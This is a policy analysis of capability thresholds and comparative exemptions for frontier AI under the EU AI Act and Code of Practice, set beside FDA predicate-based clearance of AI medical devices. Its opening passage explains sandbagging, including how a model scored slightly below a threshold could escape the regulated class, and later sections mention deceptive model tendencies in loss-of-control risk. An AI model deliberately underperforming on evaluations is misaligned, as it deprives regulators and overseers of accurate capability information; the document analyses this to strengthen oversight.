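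The R1 run failed by accident, but a company that wanted to stay out of the class could produce a low score on purpose. It might train the model to do badly on the benchmarks, or it might test a capable model with too little effort. Researchers call deliberate underperformance of this kind sandbagging. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several measures against it:

- Companies may not train on the test questions, whether to raise the score or to lower it. Regulators could look for breaches by statistical analysis or learn of them from whistleblowers.
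- The rules specify exactly how to run the question-and-answer tests, down to the prompt format and the number of runs.
- If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the method that the company says it used, the regulator's result counts.

The authors also expect reputation to discourage cheating, because customers use the same benchmarks to choose a model. This is plausible for large deceptions. A company that told the Commission its model scored 40% and told customers it scored 70% would be easy to catch.

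Near the threshold, however, a company needs to hide very little capability. Qwen 2.5 72B exceeded GPT-4o's score by 0.115. A company with such a model could get it below the threshold by having it answer about seven more GPQA questions wrongly. That is one standard error, so customers would hardly care and a statistician could not distinguish the result from bad luck. The regulator's own run might not differ "substantially" from the company's either. A hidden test set would help against a model trained to fail particular questions, but not against careless testing. The tool-based tests are even more vulnerable, because their results depend on the harness, which the proposal specifies only loosely.

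### Replacing old tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that the regulator update the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. At each update, the threshold should separate the weakest of the "most advanced" models from the strongest model outside that group. As the threshold rose, some models would leave the class. This fits the moving definition in the Act, but someone must decide which models belong to the leading group before setting the threshold that identifies them.

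The original basket of benchmarks quickly became outdated. The best model had reached 94.6% on GPQA Diamond by late August 2026, according to *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), compared with a high of 71.7% in the 2025 table. The Decoder reported in *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had removed MMLU-Pro from its index. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, which it had created, as a measure of frontier coding ability. In the study's table, o3-mini had already scored 95% on MATH level 5 and 97% on HumanEval.

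The study counts a benchmark as saturated when the top three models are within one percentage point of the maximum. By that test, GPQA, at 94.6%, would still qualify for the basket. But the answer key may be wrong for some questions, which would prevent any model from reaching 99% by answering correctly. Under the proposal, the regulator could lower the ceiling for this reason, so retiring a benchmark would be partly a matter of judgment.

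Saturation also limits the total score. A perfect result on all four tests gives 2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25 = 4.90, so no model can score higher, however capable it is. As the leading models approach that maximum, their scores converge, and smaller and smaller differences determine which models are in the class.

Changing the tests creates a different problem, because old and new scores can't be compared. When Artificial Analysis replaced three tests in its index, the top score fell from 73 to 50, although no model had become worse. A law with a threshold of 70 points would no longer have applied to any model. Hobbhahn and colleagues avoid this by tying the threshold to a reference model, which the regulator can run on the new tests. This works as long as the regulator can still run the reference model.

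### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index makes it unnecessary to rerun every old model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Epoch AI with two researchers from Google DeepMind, which paid for the work, and described it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch runs the index independently.

The method adapts item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

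Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. As capability rises, the score approaches 100% along an S-shaped curve. Each benchmark has a slope, which sets how steep its curve is. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark separates similar models better, but over a narrower range of capability.

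The method can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and a bridging model scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the bridging model's capability is one unit above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's, so the two tests are two units apart. The new model is therefore two units more capable than the old one. The formula also predicts that the old model would score about 12% on the hard test.

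With real data, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for the values that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures every other model relative to them. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end provide little information about its capability. According to Epoch's formula for the noise in benchmark results, a score of 95% leaves more than twice as much uncertainty about capability as a score of 50%, and a score of 99% leaves about five times as much. Unlike the Joint Research Centre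 formula, the index has no maximum, but it still needs a supply of new, harder tests.

### How fast the frontier moves

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rise was faster after April 2024 (0.69 units a year) than before (0.35). Alexander Barry of Epoch AI put the rate since developers introduced reasoning models at 14 points a year on the current scale, which is close to the earlier estimate when the two are converted to the same scale.

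The top-ranked model also changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes at the top of the index after February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. A regulator that updated its reference every six months would typically see three or four new leaders between updates. But most of the changes were small. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. A class defined by a margin, such as models within a year's progress of the leader, would be steadier than one limited to models that equal the leader, which would change often over minor differences.

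However, a margin is measured in points on the index, and the meaning of a point is disputed. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the spacing comes from the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A different but equally reasonable curve could space the models differently, so the objection affects a rule that covers every model within 14 points of the leader, but not a rule based on rank.

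### What one number leaves out

The index predicts most benchmark results fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. The exceptions show that different companies' models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

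Such differences can change which model leads. In September 2026, Barry reported that GPT-6 Astra had the highest general score, 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra also led in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering, 167 to 164. The Act does not specify which of these leads counts. Epoch notes that a highly specialised model may receive a low general score.

The scores also depend on which benchmark results the index includes. If Epoch split one benchmark into two similar halves, that benchmark would count twice, even though the models' answers would be the same. Developers can publish only their best results, and Epoch runs many tests itself to limit this problem. They can also tune their models to popular tests. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far those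 models lag behind.

Past scores can change, which is the greatest difficulty for legal use. Epoch estimates model scores and benchmark difficulties together, so new results for one model can alter a benchmark's estimated difficulty and therefore other models' scores. Epoch says these shifts are usually slight. Changes in the method or the set of tests can have larger effects. GPT-5, for example, scored 2.65 in Ho and colleagues' paper but 2.81 when another group recalculated the scale with a different selection of benchmarks and some human results. In November 2026, Epoch also moved the index to a new statistical method that gives better estimates of uncertainty.

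These revisions are good scientific practice, but a company needs to know whether the law applies to its model. If the threshold were a score on a continually updated index, a model could move above or below it because someone had tested a competitor. A regulator could avoid this by freezing one version of the index for each legal period, as Hobbhahn and colleagues' six-month schedule would do for their formula. Their formula is also simpler, and a company can use it to calculate its own score without anyone else's data.

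### Placing people on the same scale

A reader cannot tell from a score of 2.65 what a model can do. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried to make the scale easier to interpret by adding human results to it. It grouped published results on the same benchmarks by people's expertise and treated each group as another model.

| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 |
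| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Expert in the field | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

On this scale, an expert scores the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 scores between one expert and a committee. The Lab limits the claim to technical and scientific benchmark questions and says it does not mean models can replace experts at work. A reader of the post objected that even the "average" person, whom models supposedly passed in 2022, is still employable.

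The human data are very sparse, with only two to four results for most groups. The results listed for top performers come from the best player of GeoBench and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Lab compares the medallist's score on all five levels of the MATH benchmark with models' scores on the hardest level alone. Even the expert level is uncertain, because one group of experts scored 81.2% on GPQA Diamond and another, which OpenAI recruited, scored 69.7%. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' table, o1-preview scored 71.7%, so it beat only the second group.

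A more basic problem is that different tasks are hard for people and for models. To get the results above, the Lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, mainly common-sense and visual puzzles that people find easy. With all 38 included, the average person scored higher than the experts, because the index infers a test's difficulty mostly from how models perform. Ordinary people had taken many of the puzzles that models fail, so they received high scores, while generalists and experts had mostly taken hard science tests.

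This objection is serious for a rule about human-level performance, because the order of the human groups depended on which benchmarks the Lab left out, and it left out the ones on which people do best compared with AI. The single scale may still be useful for ranking models, because a model's abilities tend to rise together, but it cannot show that a model has reached a skilled person's general level of ability.

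The Lab's follow-up, *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, replaces the single capability with four: scientific knowledge, abstract puzzles, long tasks with tools, and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark draws on a different mix of the four. This version predicts held-out scores much better than a single scale. In most runs of the analysis, the best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles they had probably passed the average person but not the experts, and on long tasks they were reaching the level of a skilled generalist in August 2026. People still led on the older tests only because nobody had run the frontier models on them.

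Even these results depend heavily on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and without further information the analysis did not produce a single answer. The Lab therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, so the order of those groups is not a finding. Four of the ten runs still placed the human groups differently from the other six. In those four runs, the best models remained below the average person on abstract puzzles and were close to passing every human group on long tasks. Both placements fit the available scores equally well.

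## The EU Code of Practice: lighter duties for models no more capable than a safe one

The AI Act requires providers of models in its systemic-risk class to evaluate those models and reduce their risks, but it leaves most of the detail open. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code to supply that detail, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The relevant part is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. A company that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, though following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic; xAI signed only the safety chapter.

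Appendix 2 of the chapter lets a company avoid some outside scrutiny of a new model if that model is no more dangerous than one that already counts as safe. The comparison affects only how closely outsiders examine the new model, which stays in its legal class.

### The conditions

The company makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. The chapter specifies four that every company must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For any one of these, a model can be a "safe reference model" if it meets three conditions:

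1. It reached the market before the chapter's publication. Otherwise, it must have completed the chapter's full process of risk assessment and mitigation, the company must have found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, must have received a report on it.
2. The company has sufficient visibility into its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for the company's own models, and for any other model if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters.
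3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A new model is then "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

1. The company has looked for ways in which the model could cause the harm and foresees none that differ materially from those for the reference model.
2. Its scores on relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight benchmarks" are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
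3. The company knows of no difference between the models, in their safeguards or tendencies for example, that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to think it is greater.

The company must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The chapter gives no figure for this margin or for a negligible error.

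The lighter duties most obviously suit a smaller, cheaper version of a flagship model. The company knows both models well, and a second round of external testing would probably reveal little.

### Which duties fall away

| Duty | When the company is exempt |
|---|---|
| Have independent external evaluators test the model before release | The model qualifies for the risk in question |
| After release, give external evaluators free access to the most capable version, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards | The model qualifies for the risk in question |
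| Update the report to the AI Office every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | The model qualifies for every risk the company has identified |
| Publish a summary of the report on the model | The model qualifies |
| Publish a summary of the company's general safety framework | All the company's models qualify |

The chapter does not specify whether a model must qualify for every risk before its company can stop publishing a summary of the report. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lets a company publish less only about the risks for which it has shown that its model is similar to a safe one. This is the safer reading, since a model might be no better than its predecessor at biology but much better at hacking.

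The company must still evaluate the model itself, keep its risks acceptable, maintain safeguards and report serious incidents. It must also justify its use of Appendix 2 in its report to the AI Office, but it makes the judgment itself, without prior approval. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release. The interim report it must send first does not have to include the comparison with the reference model.

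No signatory is widely known to have relied on Appendix 2 in 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that none did, because the justification goes to the AI Office and a company that qualifies need not publish a summary of its report.

If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference or to complete everything it skipped for the models that relied on the first. This period applies only to the missing checks and does not entitle the company to keep selling a model it has reason to think dangerous. Suppose an incident shows that the reference model gives useful help with a chemical weapon. A model that relied on it could stay on the market for six months without the external tests, which would seem far too generous if the chapter had no other safeguards. But a serious incident involving a similar model is a reason to update the risk report within a reasonable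 time, and the company must restrict or withdraw any model whose risks are no longer acceptable.

The chapter has one other exemption based on comparison. A company need not follow the chapter's security commitment, which is meant to prevent theft, for a model less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A thief would presumably gain little from stealing it. Unlike Appendix 2, this exemption applies even if no one has judged the downloadable model safe.

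### What a lower score can show

A lower benchmark score is evidence of lower risk only if the benchmark tracks the risk. METR lists tests companies might use, such as Cybench for hacking, but warns that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto real-world harm. For example, two models might correctly answer the same number of questions about viruses while one is much better at planning long series of experiments.

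Loss of control is an even harder case because it depends on a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. A slightly weaker model that deceives its users more often could be more dangerous than the reference model. The chapter disqualifies models with known differences that materially increase the risk. However, a company may miss such differences if it doesn't look hard enough, and the exemption removes the outside evaluators who might have found them.

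The scores must also reflect what the models can do. The chapter requires companies to run the benchmarks with state-of-the-art elicitation, to guard against deliberate underperformance, and to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. These requirements matter most for the new model, since weak testing would make it look safer than it is. The reference model's score is dangerous if it is too high, perhaps because test questions leaked into that model's training data, since a new model could then be considerably more capable without exceeding it.

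Equal effort does not guarantee a fair test either. A harness that engineers spent months adapting to the old model may suit the new one poorly. Refusals can also lower a score, so the company should compare versions with their safeguards switched off and assess the safeguards separately.

### Old models as references

Models that were on the market before 10 July 2025 can be references even if nobody has assessed them under the chapter. When the Code appeared, a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Their developers can use them as references unless they have reasonable grounds to think the models' risks are unacceptable.

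The practical reason for this was that no reference would otherwise have existed on the first day. The public had also been using these models without a known catastrophe, but a few months of use is poor evidence about rare disasters.

This weakness matters less as the field advances, because the capabilities of these old models are fixed and new flagship models soon exceed them. But OpenAI could still release a model in 2028 that is no more capable than o3 and avoid external testing, even if nobody had ever fully assessed o3. A new company would have no old model of its own and would usually know too little about a competitor's to rely on it, so it would first have to put at least one model through the full process.

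### Showing that a model is no more capable

Finding no statistically significant difference between the two models does not show that they are equally capable, because the test may have been too short to detect one.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug is no worse than the standard one, and they use a non-inferiority trial to solve it. Before the trial, they choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall they would accept. The new drug passes only if the whole confidence interval is on the acceptable side of that margin. An equivalence trial is similar but sets a limit in both directions.

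Appendix 2 needs only an upper limit on the difference in scores, because a less capable model is no cause for concern. That limit, the margin, would be the largest increase in score that does not materially increase the risk. To pass, the company would have to show that the upper end of the confidence interval for the new model's lead over the safe model is below the margin.

Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points, and the company treats the two models' results as independent.

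| Questions | Reference model | New model | 95% interval for new model's lead | Significant difference? | Lead shown to be under 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 76% | −2.0 to 34.0 | No | No |
| 200 | 60% | 60% | −9.6 to 9.6 | No | No |
| 2,000 | 60% | 61% | −2.0 to 4.0 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 60% | 62% | 0.1 to 3.9 | Yes | Yes |

In the 50-question test, the new model gets 38 answers right against the reference model's 30, and the difference is still not significant. A company that relied on significance could therefore get its exemption by running a short test. Under the non-inferiority rule, a short test makes the exemption harder to get. With 200 questions, even identical scores are not enough, and the new model would have to score about 5 points below the reference to pass. If the models were equally capable, the company would need about 1,500 questions for an 80% chance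 of showing it, or fewer if it compared their answers question by question.

The chapter's wording is compatible with this approach but does not clearly require it. "Within a negligible margin of error" could mean that the new model may exceed the reference by a negligible amount, or that the measurement error must be negligible. Samwald and colleagues include large enough samples and measures of statistical power, which is a test's chance of detecting a real difference, among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound. The required safety margin also suggests that uncertainty should count against the company.

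The rule that all scores be lower or equal would be very strict without some tolerance. A new model exactly as capable as the reference would score higher on any given benchmark about half the time. With five independent benchmarks and no ties, its chance of passing all five would be about 1 in 32.

Statistics cannot determine how large the margin should be. Someone has to decide how many extra correct answers would make an attack materially more likely. The same difficulty arises when a company wants to disregard a minor increase, because it may do so only if the increase does not materially raise the risk. The company therefore needs some of the knowledge about risk that the comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

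### Can capability drift upwards?

If each new model can be slightly more capable than its reference, the small increases could add up to a large one over a series of comparisons. American medical devices have reached the market through chains of this kind. Whether the Code allows such chains depends on whether a model that received the exemption can itself become a reference.

Suppose that a company has fully assessed model A, which scores 50%, and that an increase of 2 points counts as minor. Model B scores 52% and qualifies for lighter duties by comparison with A. Model C scores 54%, so it qualifies only if the company may compare it with B.

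To be a reference, B must have completed the full process of assessment and mitigation. Measure 1.2 requires every model to go through this process before it reaches the market, with no exception for similarly safe models, so one could argue that B has completed it in the reduced form that applied to B. On this reading, C can rely on B, and the chain can continue. Ten releases after A, a model could score 70% even though no external evaluator has tested any model since A.

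But under Appendix 2, if A loses its status, the company must complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process for B. This implies that B had not completed the full process before, and so could not have been a reference for C. This is the better reading, and it also fits the chapter's instruction to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The chapter would still be clearer if it barred exempt models from serving as references.

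Even under the looser reading, capability would not be able to rise without limit. Measure 4.1 requires a company to define measurable risk levels in terms of capabilities and to judge every model against them before release. These levels do not rise automatically with each new reference model. Through a chain of comparisons, a company's models could reach the next level without external testing, but the company's own assessment should still detect this.

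The stricter reading does allow the reference to rise. The company could have external evaluators test C, complete the full process and then use C as the reference for later models. That is much less worrying, because someone outside the company would have examined the higher level of capability.

A company might also try to improve an old model and still treat it as a reference from before July 2025. The Commission's guidelines give this some support, since they treat later developments from the same large training run as part of the same model. But the chapter's glossary prevents it by defining "model", for these comparisons, as a single version.

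### An earlier proposal to exempt known-safe models

Two years before the Code, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered a similar idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They discussed regulating only models that exceed the most capable ones already shown to lack sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They reasoned that regulators should not expect a model to be dangerous if it performs worse than one known to be safe in this sense. The set of regulated models would shrink as regulators learned more. Anderljung later became a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code's safety chapter.

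The paper presents this as one option and makes no definite recommendation. Its main objection is that a regulator would have to predict whether a model will be safe, because the rule is meant to apply before training, when the regulator would know only how the company plans to build the model. A new model might use less computing power than a known-safe one but have a better algorithm or better data. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that any difference might make the new model risky, unless the regulator can tell trivial differences from important ones. The information needed for that may be commercially sensitive and hard to interpret.

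The Code avoids part of this problem because the company compares finished models, which it can test. A wrong comparison is also less risky under the Code. Under the 2023 proposal, a model that fell below the threshold would be exempt from the regulation altogether, whereas under the Code it is exempt only from some external checks and publication duties.

The 2023 proposal requires evidence that the reference model lacks dangerous capabilities. The Code is more permissive, allowing a reference model to have them if its safeguards make the risk acceptable. A new model with the same capabilities and benchmark scores but weaker safeguards could then be much more dangerous, so the company has to compare the models' safeguards as carefully as their scores.

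## AI medical devices in the United States: equivalence to an earlier device

Since 1976, American law has let companies bring many medical devices to market by comparing them with earlier ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides devices into three classes by risk. A new kind of device normally starts in Class III, the strictest, where the company usually needs clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. The company can avoid this by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, which the FDA calls the predicate. The new device then joins the predicate's class, which determines much of the scrutiny it receives. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

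### From predicate to clearance

IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, quotes the FDA's wording of the test. In practice it has four steps:

1. The company chooses a predicate.
2. It shows that the new device has the same intended use, such as finding possible tumours on a lung scan.
3. It compares the technology. If the technological characteristics are the same, the devices are substantially equivalent.
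4. If the technology differs, the company must show that the differences "do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness", and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

A device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate can take a route called De Novo, in which the FDA assesses the device on its own evidence. Later devices can then cite that device as a predicate.

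Most AI devices pass because of the fourth step. Suppose an older program looks for lung tumours using rules that engineers wrote, and a new one uses a neural network trained on thousands of scans. The technology is quite different, but the company can argue that the safety questions are still how many tumours the program misses and how often it flags healthy tissue. It can answer them by testing the program on stored scans that doctors have already diagnosed. It does not have to show that patients do better when doctors use the program, or choose the best available device as its predicate. The EU AI Act, by contrast, compares models with the most advanced ones.

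The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,553 through 510(k) (96.2%), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. None of them uses generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found the same 510(k) share among 1,430 entries up to the end of 2025. They counted each separately authorised version of a device, so the number of distinct products is smaller. However, the list is incomplete because the agency finds devices mainly by looking for AI terms in public documents, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

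### Predicates without AI

A device can cite a predicate that itself got to market by citing an earlier one, and these links can go back several generations. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, examined the predicate networks of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. They also looked at what the AI in each device did and whether companies had recalled the device.

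More than a third of the devices had a first-generation predicate (the earlier device used to show equivalence) without AI. For some haematology and radiology devices, the most recent predicate with an AI component dated from 2001. The AI's task often changed from one device to the next in the chain of predicates, especially in radiology, and the researchers considered this a safety concern.

This is often called predicate drift. For example, a program that only displays scans might serve as the predicate for one that measures tumours, which might then serve as the predicate for one that judges whether a tumour is growing. Each step may look small, but the last program could harm patients in ways the first could not.

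A device cleared through 510(k) can serve as the predicate for another device, whereas the EU Code of Practice, on the better reading, prevents a model that received lighter duties from serving as a reference for another. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, identified 141 different main predicates for the AI devices cleared in 2024, and 137 of these had come through 510(k). Fifty of the predicates were not on the FDA's AI list, so reliance on predicates without AI was about as common as in the earlier study. The list has gaps, however, so some of the 50 may contain AI.

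Half of the predicates had been on the market for less than 2.2 years. A recent predicate probably makes each comparison more relevant, but it also lengthens the chain of predicates. If every device cited a predicate that was 2.2 years old, the chain would grow by four or five devices in a decade.

Equivalence to a predicate also provides little information about how a device compares with its current competitors. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software that analyses plaque in the heart's arteries, distinguishes clearance from evidence that competing products agree. Two programs could each be equivalent to their own predicates and still give different measurements of the same patient.

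### Equivalence, speed and safety

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a pacemaker that reached the market through 510(k) and later failed, the US Supreme Court repeated a lower court's remark that the process is "focused on equivalence, not safety". This is a little too strong for the current test, since a company with new technology must show that its device is as safe as the predicate. But that comparison is of little use if nobody knows how safe the predicate is.

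Defenders of the 510(k) route mainly argue that it is fast and builds on known products. In 2024, the median AI device took 151 days to get through 510(k), compared with 372 days for De Novo, according to Almarie and colleagues. Only nine devices took the De Novo route, and they were more novel, so the use of an earlier device for comparison does not explain the whole difference. Still, when a company makes a small improvement to a well-understood scanner, repeating every clinical test would be expensive, and doctors would learn little from it.

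The defence is weaker when nobody has studied the predicate much. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) covers AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025, and argues that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates. According to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*, the researchers linked only 34 of the devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Only three devices had been through a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The researchers searched published papers and the trial links in FDA summaries, so they may have missed some studies, but probably too few to change the conclusion.

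Recalls provide some evidence about whether this matters. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these events. Companies began 43% of the recalls within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

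Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also links missing information about clinical studies to a higher risk of recall, but reports that companies had formally withdrawn few devices from the market.

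These results do not show that more testing would have prevented the recalls. Lee and colleagues relied on public summaries, which the FDA says omit most of what companies may submit, so some devices in the "no validation" group may have had tests the public cannot see. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events, possibly because their products are more widely used and doctors have more chances to find faults. Still, a trial in ordinary clinics might catch the kind of error that appears within months of clearance. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring such trials or issuing clearances that expire unless the company produces confirming data.

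A 510(k) clearance means that the FDA accepted a device as comparable to one particular earlier device. It does not show whether patients benefit from either device, and how good the earlier one was remains unknown unless someone has tested it independently.

### A threshold fixed in advance: IDx-DR

The FDA used an absolute threshold for IDx-DR, a test for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. The test, now sold as LumineticsCore, analyses photographs of the eye and gives a result without a specialist. The FDA had never authorised an autonomous AI diagnostic system before, so it reviewed the test through its De Novo pathway.

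*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018) describes the study behind that decision. The researchers enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics who had diabetes but no history of retinopathy. Trained photographers took more detailed images, and experts at a specialist reading centre graded them to establish the right answers. The researchers compared the AI's results with those grades and did not require it to match or beat any clinician.

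The researchers set minimum values for sensitivity and specificity in advance. Sensitivity is the share of people with more than mild retinopathy whom the test identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears.

| Measure | Required | Achieved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | Above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

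The test's specificity clearly meets the requirement, because the whole interval lies above it. The interval for sensitivity extends below the required 85%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below that threshold. The sensitivity estimate is less precise because only 198 participants had the condition.

A clinic can use these numbers to estimate how often the test will be right, which it could not do from a ranking. About 24% of the trial's participants had more than mild retinopathy. Among 1,000 similar people, the test would correctly flag about 208, miss 30 and wrongly flag 71, so about three in four positive results would be correct. If only 10% of a clinic's patients had the condition, just over half of the positive results would be correct.

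The trial measured how accurately the system detected retinopathy in American primary care under a set procedure. It did not test whether the clinics' own doctors would have done better, or whether people who took the test kept more of their sight. A sensitivity of 85% means missing 15 of every 100 people with the condition, which was presumably acceptable because many people with diabetes would otherwise get no eye examination.

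The FDA can combine fixed thresholds with comparison to a predicate. When it grants a De Novo request, it can attach special controls, such as required clinical testing, that later devices of the same type must also meet. Developers of later retinopathy tests have continued to run prospective studies. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a successor to IDx-DR that takes one image of each eye with a handheld camera, instead of two with a larger camera. Its maker tested the new version on patients at eight primary care sites, with input from the FDA on the study's design. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of another company's test, with more than 1,200 patients in total. Comparison with an earlier device is more informative when the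 first device in the chain and its successors all have to pass a demanding test.

### Comparison with clinicians

Other developers compare AI with the people who currently do the work. In a typical reader study, several doctors interpret the same scans with and without the AI, often some weeks apart so that they do not remember the cases. The researchers then compare both sets of answers with the confirmed diagnoses. Some studies instead compare the doctors with the AI working alone. These studies do not measure whether the AI helps doctors, since a program can be accurate by itself and still distract the doctor who uses it.

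If a reader study has only five doctors, adding thousands of scans does not remove the uncertainty about its results, because those five may be unusually good or bad. Researchers must also choose how many of the scans show disease. Standard screening in a large Swedish trial found about 5 breast cancers per 1,000 women, so 200 ordinary mammograms would contain only about one detectable cancer. Reader studies therefore usually include a much higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see, and doctors who know this may look harder or call a scan suspicious more readily.

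*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 305 of 691 FDA device summaries reported how the data had been collected. Of those, 252 relied only on retrospective data, which comes from past cases. Six devices had a reported randomised trial. A reader study can establish that doctors interpret a chosen set of scans better with AI, but it doesn't show whether they would do so in routine practice, when their readings affect patients' care.

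The Swedish trial, called MASAI, tested AI in routine breast screening instead. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, January 2026) reports its final results. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. The trial therefore compared two ways of organising the work, both involving radiologists.

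The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. Among almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's non-inferiority standard (HealthDay, *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*, 2026).

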